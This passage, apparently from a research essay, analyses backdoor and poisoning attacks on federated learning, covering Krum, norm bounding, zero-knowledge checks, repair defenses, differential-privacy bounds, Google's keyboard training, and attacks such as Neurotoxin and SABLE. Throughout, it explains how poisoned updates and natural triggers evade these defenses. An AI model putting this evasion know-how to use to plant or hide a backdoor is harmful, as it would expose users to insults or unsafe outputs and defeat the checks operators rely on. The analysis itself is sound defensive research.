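The ratio falls a long way because of how the test was designed. Each client held about 556 ordinary pictures, so WOW planes were just over half of that one client's data, and few real users have a collection like that. If a model got 78% of ordinary pictures right and every WOW plane wrong, its accuracy for that client would be about 38%. The ratio would then be roughly one half, even though the model would be equally accurate on ordinary pictures for all 90 clients.

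Another objection is that the researchers built the rare sets by hand. CIFAR-10 contains neither airline's planes, so the added pictures come from a different source and may differ from the rest in more than the paint. With only ten clients in a round, a single unusual client also stands out more than it might among thousands of phones whose owners all differ. These are good reasons not to assume that the effect would be the same size in a real system. Its direction is harder to dispute, because it follows from the scoring rule. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, note more generally that rules of this kind usually assume that clients have similar data, which is seldom true in federated learning.

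Larger rounds would have two opposing effects on clients with rare data. In a round of ten, another client with the same rare data is one of about seven neighbors and lowers a client's score noticeably, but six such clients among 6,500 barely affect it. However, Multi-Krum drops only as many clients as the server assumes to be malicious. If that is 0.1% of 6,500, it drops six or seven and keeps nearly everyone with unusual data. The harm to honest people therefore depends on how many attackers the company prepares for. It is small if the skeptics are right that attackers are few, but serious if the company prepares for 10% or 20%.

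Adding noise has a similar side effect, even though it doesn't reject anyone. It reduced accuracy more on pictures of Southwest planes than on other pictures, probably because the model learns a rare class from few examples and noise more easily obscures their contribution.

### Checking updates that the server can't see

Krum requires access to each individual update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates even simple checks such as norm bounding.

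The usual way around this is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client convince the server that an update meets some condition without revealing the update. The condition is nearly always a limit on size. *OPA* (2024) describes proofs that bound either the L2 norm or the L∞ norm (the largest single entry of the update) as typical. *Armadillo* (2025) includes both proofs in a single-server system. *PRECAD* (2021) instead splits each update between two servers, neither of which can read its half. Together the servers can verify that the client clipped the update, with only a negligible chance of missing a client who didn't.

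In Lycklama and colleagues' system, the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to check these proofs and combine the updates of a model with 262,000 weights. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports rounds of 6,500 phones for Google's keyboard. At 19 to 20 seconds per phone, each round would take about 35 hours of computation, which Google would have to spread over many machines.

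Checking only a random sample of the weights reduces the work. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of its weights. If the server checks s weights at random, it misses all of those with probability at most 0.995^s, which falls below one in 100 million at about 3,700 checks, or 1.4% of this model's weights. An attacker who could do enough damage while exceeding the limit in fewer weights might escape detection.

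Proofs can also cover more than size. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests a type of signature that lets the server notice when one client submits twice, without learning who the client is. Otherwise, a compromised phone could submit ten updates per round and count as ten phones in the compromised share, M. A client can even prove that it carried out a training step correctly, according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026). That would rule out most model poisoning, because the attacker could no longer send arbitrary numbers, but it would still allow data poisoning. An attacker who relabels pictures of Southwest planes as trucks and then runs the normal software has trained correctly, so the proof would be valid.

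The checks that work with secure aggregation mostly enforce a norm bound, which edge-case backdoors already get past. They are still worth having, because without them the server could not enforce a norm bound.

### Combining two weak defenses

The server can also repair the model after malicious updates have entered it. It might retrain the model on trusted data, remove neurons that seem unnecessary for ordinary inputs, or train a new model to imitate the combined outputs of the clients' models. Retraining needs only the averaged model, so it works with secure aggregation, but imitation requires each client's model. Fang and Chen tested two defenses based on imitation and one based on removing neurons. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of 20, all three attacks they tried, including Neurotoxin, got past all three defenses.

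"Hammer and Anvil", by Fenaux and colleagues, offers an explanation based on δ, the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Rules that compare or limit updates work well when δ is large, because the malicious updates stand out, and badly when it is small. Repair works well when δ is small, because a backdoor that changed the model only slightly is easy to train away, and badly when δ is large. An attacker who faces only one kind of defense can choose δ to evade it. If the server uses both, δ must be small enough to pass the comparison and large enough to survive the repair, and with the right pair of defenses there may be no such value.

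Their repair step retrains the model on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client holds, while limiting the size of each training step. On its own, it failed when one of 20 clients was malicious. The table shows how many malicious clients were needed to push backdoor accuracy above 50% on CIFAR-10, first under each rule alone and then with the repair added. FLAME filters updates mainly by their direction, Multi-Metrics scores them by three measures of distance, and median-of-means averages them in groups and takes the median of the group averages.

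| Rule | Attackers needed, rule alone | Attackers needed, with repair | Backdoor accuracy, with repair | Ordinary accuracy, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three rows give accuracies with eight malicious clients, and the last two give them with however many it took to break the defense. The first three results are impressive because the attacker again knew the defense and every honest update in advance. They also held on handwritten digits and when clients had uneven data. The same three combinations kept backdoor accuracy at 3% to 4% against eight malicious clients using Neurotoxin, an attack that doesn't adapt to the defense.

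Still, the paper calls these three "undefeated" only in the sense that the backdoor worked less than half the time. Against Multi-Metrics with repair, it worked on more than a third of the inputs. Fenaux and colleagues also call the loss of ordinary accuracy minimal, but on CIFAR-10 it was 5 to 10 points, measured against the 84.6% that the undefended model scored with the same number of attackers. On digits, accuracy stayed near 98%. Their claim to break existing defenses is also somewhat broader than their tests, since they designed attacks on 13 defenses and ran them against seven.

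None of these was an edge-case backdoor, and all appear to have used artificial triggers. Retraining will probably work less well against backdoors that use rare inputs. The clean pictures come from the ordinary data, so they would include few or no Southwest planes with the right label, and retraining could remove the backdoor only as a side effect. It might just as easily remove what honest clients had taught the model about unusual planes. Krum would also still reject those clients before the repair began.

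The three successful combinations all need to inspect individual updates. Norm bounding with repair does not, and its result of four attackers among 20 clients is much better than one. Four attackers are 20% of the clients, far more than the skeptics consider realistic for phones. Although this combination is less successful, it may be more useful to a keyboard company that wants to keep secure aggregation and has clean text to retrain on.

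Papers proposing newer defenses still treat durable backdoors as a hard case. *FedSurrogate* (2026), one such paper, says that Neurotoxin is harder to catch with any defense that looks for model updates with unusual directions or lengths.

### A guarantee against a few attackers

Unlike these defenses, differential privacy can limit the effect of every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented. The noise in earlier tests was too weak to do this. With enough noise, training satisfies client-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one client changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ (unrelated to the distance in "Hammer and Anvil"). An outcome could be, for example, "the finished model completes this sentence with an insult".

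Let p₀ be the probability of that outcome without any attackers. With one attacker, it is at most e^ε p₀ + δ. Applying the same rule to a second attacker gives at most e^(2ε) p₀ + (e^ε + 1)δ, and so on. For k attackers, as *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) states the bound, the probability is at most

e^(kε) p₀ + δ (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

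Suppose ε is 1 and honest training would produce the bad outcome once in 10,000 runs, so p₀ is 0.0001. With five attackers, the first term is 148 × 0.0001, or about 1.5%. The second term is 86δ, which is negligible if δ is one in a million. With ten attackers, the first term is 22,026 × 0.0001, or about 2.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

The same paper uses this to calculate a limit on the number of attackers, below which the model's most likely answer to a given input is guaranteed not to change. If training gives the right answer an average confidence of 99% and the runner-up 0.01%, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ the guarantee covers up to four attackers. The model is usually less confident on rare inputs, so the guarantee covers fewer attackers for the inputs that edge-case backdoors target.

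An attack that exceeds that number may still fail, because the bound assumes the worst possible attack and real ones may be much less efficient. But the guarantee no longer applies. Extending it to 100,000 phones, the skeptics' upper limit for model poisoning among a billion phones, would require an ε below 0.0001. That would take so much noise that the model could learn almost nothing.

Fang and Chen describe another certified defense, which trains several models on random subsets of the clients and combines their predictions by vote. This multiplies the amount of training required. A different certified defense guarantees correct answers only if the trigger is a small enough change to the input, so it doesn't protect against a natural photograph with no added trigger. Both kinds of defense also usually reduce accuracy.

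### What Google's keyboard uses now

Google trains its Gboard models with a guarantee of this kind, using clipping and substantial noise. Until recently, phones computed their own updates and secure aggregation hid them. Daly and colleagues, all at Google, describe a replacement already in production. Phones now encrypt and upload the training data itself, and a program inside protected server hardware does all the training. The hardware proves which program it is running (attestation) and releases only the results that the published program allows. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described such hardware as used mainly for statistics, such as finding words missing from Gboard's dictionary, and called model training a promising next step.

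The purpose of all this is to protect users from the company, and Daly and colleagues report no tests with malicious phones. The privacy guarantee nevertheless limits what such phones can do. Google states it as a number ρ, in a variant of differential privacy called zCDP, and smaller values mean more privacy. The best new English model has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous production model, with no loss on the main measures of typing. For this variant, standard results imply that k attackers can raise a probability of p₀ to at most

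exp(−(√ln(1/p₀) − k√ρ)²),

as long as the difference inside the parentheses is positive. With p₀ at 0.0001 again, this gives:

| Malicious phones | Previous model (ρ = 0.641) | New model (ρ = 0.215) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 5 | No bound | 60% |
| 7 | No bound | No bound |

So the guarantee protects well against one or two phones but not at all against seven. One of the new English models used data from 11.8 million phones, and even 0.01% of those would be 1,180. Google's noise is strong by the standards of this debate, but its formal guarantee stops protecting at far fewer phones than either side has in mind.

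Clipping is probably the more useful protection at that scale. If the server simply averages 6,500 clipped contributions per round for 5,000 rounds, attackers with 0.01% of the phones can contribute at most the equivalent of half a full-length update over all of training, and attackers with 0.1% can contribute at most five.

Moving the training to the server also stops a malicious phone from sending an update of its own design. This rules out model poisoning in its usual form, including Neurotoxin and the strongest edge-case attacks, unless someone breaks into the protected hardware. Data poisoning is still possible, because the phone can upload false text and the program will train on it. But attackers must upload the text before training starts, so they can't adapt to the model as it develops.

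However, attackers do not need their backdoor to last as long under the new system, which uses every upload about equally often and spaces the uses as far apart as possible. In the English model, each phone's data was used at most three times in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Different phones' data is used at different times, so poisoned text from a large group of phones would be spread across all of training, including the last rounds before release.

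This even spacing is fairer than the selection it replaced. The old system trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each but used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available, so each phone that took part did so 2.3 times on average, more than the "at most once" often assumed for large systems. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were also more likely to be picked. The skeptics' percentages depend on an attacker with 0.01% of the phones getting 0.01% of the turns, which was true under the old system only if the attacker's phones behaved like everyone else's.

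Protected hardware could also ease the conflict between inspection and privacy, because a program inside it could compare individual updates without showing them to Google. The published design doesn't include such a check. If Google added one, attackers could read its rules because anyone can inspect the program. Google could keep some settings private, however. A rule like Krum would still exclude people who type unusual things.

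Protected hardware on the clients' side is another possible defense. Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, runs training inside such hardware at each participating organization, so the server can verify which code produced an update before using it. This suits hospitals and banks, where norm bounding is weakest and adding enough noise is hardest. Google averages its noise over 6,500 phones, and the same noise averaged over 20 hospitals would be 325 times as large in each weight. But the server can verify only the code, so a dishonest hospital could still run it on false records.

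## How much harm these backdoors could do

A backdoor that survives every defense may still be hardly worth planting. Its value to an attacker, and the accuracy or privacy a company should give up to prevent it, depend on what it does to people once the model is in use. A rough measure of the daily harm is

N × q × a × s,

where N is the number of requests the model handles in a day, q is the share of them that contain the trigger, a is the backdoor's success rate on those, and s is the severity of one wrong answer. Attack papers measure a and mostly illustrate the rest with examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that federated models serve billions of requests a day, but that is N, and a backdoor affects only the share q.

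### Rarity against reach

Suppose a keyboard handles a billion sentences a day, and the attacker's phrase appears in one sentence in a million. If the backdoor always works, users see the attacker's words 1,000 times a day. If it works half the time, they see them 500 times. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person may type the phrase several times.

The same frequency determines how much honest training opposes the backdoor. Suppose also that 6,500 phones take part in each round, as in Google's keyboard, and that each trains on 1,000 sentences:

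| Frequency of the phrase | Exposures a day | Honest sentences with the phrase, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.0065 (one every 154 rounds) |

An attacker who wants ten times the reach therefore faces ten times as many honest examples. But the phrase may not have to be extremely rare. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones, the skeptics' ceiling for model poisoning, would have an average of 0.65 phones in each round. If those phones trained only on the false phrase, they would supply 650 false examples per round. That is a tenth of the number of honest examples for the most common phrase in the table, the same number as for a phrase that appears in one sentence in 10,000 (100,000 exposures a day), and a hundred times the number for a phrase that appears in one in a million.

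This count only shows which side has more examples, not that so few phones could move the model far enough to plant the backdoor, which norm bounding makes difficult. Still, on these invented but plausible figures, a phrase can have few honest examples to counteract the backdoor and yet reach thousands of people a day.

### Small groups and severe failures

Wang and colleagues concede that edge-case failures would be rare and would not affect a large share of users. They worry that the failures would fall disproportionately on small groups, such as people of a particular ethnicity or people whose handwriting is uncommon where most of the data come from. Their experiment with photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume illustrates this.

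An average over all users hides this kind of concentration. If the phrase in the example were the name of a town, and its 50,000 residents accounted for nearly all of the 1,000 daily exposures, each resident would see the attacker's words about once every 50 days.

There is less evidence on severity. In the costume experiment, the attacker's label was irrelevant rather than insulting. As examples of worse outcomes, Wang and colleagues cite reports of image software attaching racist labels to people from minorities, and safety concerns about rare situations in automated driving. These examples involve ordinary failures rather than attacks. They show that rare mistakes can be serious, but since models also make such mistakes without an attacker, a backdoor is responsible only for the harm it adds.

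Untargeted poisoning affects every user. If the keyboard makes one prediction per sentence, losing one percentage point of accuracy adds ten million wrong suggestions a day, 10,000 times the backdoor's 1,000 exposures. The backdoor does more harm only if one exposure is more than 10,000 times as bad as one unhelpful suggestion. That is plausible if the keyboard suggests an insult about someone's ethnicity, but not if it misspells an airline's name.

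### What else the attacker could do with the phones

Skeptics also doubt that anyone able to mount such an attack would bother. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that phones cost about $25 each, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million and a million would cost $25 million. In many edge-case experiments, the attacker controls 1% of clients. In a system with a billion users, that would take 10 million phones, costing $250 million. For model poisoning, the attacker must also root each phone, taking full control of its operating system.

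Instead of buying phones, an attacker could rent access to a large undetected botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. Either way, the attacker has to evade malware scanners and Android's tampering checks. They may also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the company changes its app and training tasks.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the same engineers could instead steal login details, commit bank or advertising fraud, or spread ransomware. They could also alter the app on the hijacked phones to imitate a poisoned model. An insider who could reach 10% or more of clients could probably also control the training server, so would not need to pose as a client.

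This is a strong argument about criminals who want money. At $2.5 million for 100,000 phones, a backdoor with 1,000 exposures a day for 100 days costs $25 per exposure, even before paying any engineers. The attack may also fail. In Chen and colleagues' more realistic tests, some backdoors still had high success rates on image and text data, but raising the share of poisoned data or clients didn't reliably make an attack stronger. An attacker who only poisons data also can't easily check progress, because the phone's user gets answers from a different model than the one being trained.

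The comparison is weaker for attackers with other aims. Altering the app on 100,000 hijacked phones affects only the people who use those phones, while a backdoor in the shared model can reach every other user. Stealing login details is an alternative only for an attacker with a botnet, because phones the attacker bought don't hold anyone else's details. An organization that already has the devices pays nothing extra for hardware, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a company that smears a competitor through its own employees' phones, though the company would risk being caught. Data poisoning also doesn't require rooting the phone.

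### Backdoors on common words

Neurotoxin most directly challenges the trade-off between rarity and reach, because it helps backdoors on common phrases survive tens or hundreds of rounds of honest training. Zhang and colleagues consider their one-word trigger especially harmful because a user sets it off by typing one common word for a skin color.

However, the keyboard first suggests "people", then "are" if the user accepts, and the insult only if the user accepts again. Suppose the word appears in one sentence in 10,000, which gives 100,000 chances a day, and that users accept a tenth of suggestions. The insult would then appear 1,000 times a day, the same number as for the rare phrase in the earlier example. People who type the whole phrase themselves would add to this number, but they would see the insult even without a one-word trigger.

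A widely seen backdoor is also easier to discover. Suppose one exposure in 10,000 leads to a complaint, and the company withdraws the model after ten complaints. That takes 100,000 exposures on average, however common the phrase is. Ten complaints would arrive in about two and a half hours at a million exposures a day, and in 100 days at 1,000 a day. If the company could react instantly, a common-phrase backdoor and a rare-phrase one would do the same total harm. In practice, investigating and sending out a new model takes time, so the common-phrase backdoor would do more harm, but less than a thousand times as much.

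In most of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, though, one update in ten was malicious, so their results don't show that an attacker controlling a realistic number of phones could achieve this reach.

### Natural changes to ordinary pictures

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, challenge the trade-off in image classification. They object that most research uses artificial patches that would rarely occur in real life, so their attack, SABLE, makes realistic changes to ordinary pictures. In one task, a hair-color classifier labels people as black-haired when they wear sunglasses. In the other, a traffic-sign classifier misreads a stop sign as a priority sign when a small blue hat appears above it.

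Image-editing software added the sunglasses and hats to existing photographs, so the attacker had the same picture with and without the trigger. SABLE teaches the model to represent the two versions differently, which makes the trigger easier to recognize. It also keeps the malicious update close to the shared model so that defenses are less likely to reject it. Much like Neurotoxin, it largely avoids changing the weights that matter most for ordinary pictures.

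Each simulation had eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Herath and colleagues describe the malicious share as 10–20% in their introduction, but two out of eight is 25%. The table gives success rates for an ordinary backdoor, followed by those for SABLE. The two hair-color columns are for different image classifiers, and FilterFL is a recent defense that tries to identify and exclude the backdoor's part of the updates:

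| Defense | Hair color, ResNet-18 | Hair color, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77% / 81% | 92% / 92% | 97% / 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80% / 87% | 85% / 84% | 98% / 99% |
| Multi-Krum | 52% / 85% | 79% / 95% | 63% / 98% |
| FLAME | 59% / 60% | 70% / 80% | 99% / 99% |
| FilterFL | 62% / 88% | 58% / 78% | 90% / 90% |

SABLE's advantage is largest against Multi-Krum, but the attack also lowered the model's accuracy there. With ResNet-18, accuracy on ordinary hair-color pictures was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained the model, a drop that a company with a good benchmark would notice.

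The results show that defenses tuned to artificial patches can fail against natural triggers. They are weaker evidence of how many inputs such a backdoor would affect. Herath and colleagues call their triggers in-distribution because the pictures look plausible, but plausible pictures can still be rare. Stop signs wearing blue hats are edge cases because honest clients would have almost no pictures of them.

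Sunglasses are a better test because many people wear them, so honest clients may well have had correctly labeled examples. The paper doesn't report how many they had. The two attackers held 600 edited pictures in a system with about 8,000 training images. The paper also doesn't test an unattacked model on the same edited pictures. Such a model might have labeled some of them "black" anyway, since dark glasses could confuse a hair-color classifier.

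In a separate test with ten clients, SABLE succeeded more often as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%. At 40%, its success rate was 100% under plain averaging, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Even 10% is 1,000 times the skeptics' upper limit for model poisoning on phones. Herath and colleagues didn't test norm bounding on its own or how long the backdoor lasts after the attackers leave, and they leave real devices and physical objects to future work. Their evidence is therefore most relevant to small groups of organizations.

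### Who sets the backdoor off

Reach matters less when the attacker can produce the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish attacks that help someone evade a system with a specially made input from those that disrupt the service for ordinary users. Natural triggers can do either:

| Trigger | Who produces it | Who meets the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | The attacker, in every picture | Whoever relies on the model for that picture |
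| Sunglasses | The attacker, or anyone who wears them | The wearer, or whoever relies on the model |
| Hat on a stop sign | The attacker, once per sign | People in or near any car that uses the model |
| Southwest plane | Anyone who photographs one | The photographer |
| Common phrase | Anyone who types it | The person typing |

Herath and colleagues assume that the attacker presents the trigger, for example by standing in front of a camera in sunglasses. Such an attacker needs only one success. WeBank, a Chinese bank, already uses federated learning to predict credit risk, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. If someone planted a backdoor that approved applications with an unusual combination of details, a single large loan might make the attack worthwhile, even if no honest applicant ever had that combination.

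A backdoor's success rate should be assessed separately from its severity. Under plain averaging, SABLE succeeded 100% of the time on stop signs and 81–92% on hair color, a fairly small difference. But a wrong hair color is usually trivial, while a car that fails to stop could kill someone. The skeptics' comparison with other options applies here too, because someone who can attach a hat to a stop sign can also cover or remove the sign. The backdoor's advantage to an attacker is that human drivers would still see a stop sign, so the tampering might go unreported.

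### Evidence of real incidents

One web search and two preprint searches found no named case of a backdoor in a deployed federated system. They did not cover news archives or AI incident databases, so a reported case may exist. The closest match was Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues' *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, a book chapter on healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. According to its abstract, each example includes documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, so every example could come from research. The abstract does not mention a specific deployment.

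Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which backdoors manipulate a phone's word predictions about political events. Zhang and colleagues think Neurotoxin is simple enough that attackers may already have discovered and used something like it, but they cite no case.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against some backdoors than others. Keyboards trained with federated learning have been in use for years, and an insult suggested after a common phrase would probably have led to complaints and screenshots. A backdoor on a rare phrase might look like an ordinary mistake, and one that only the attacker triggers might never be discovered.
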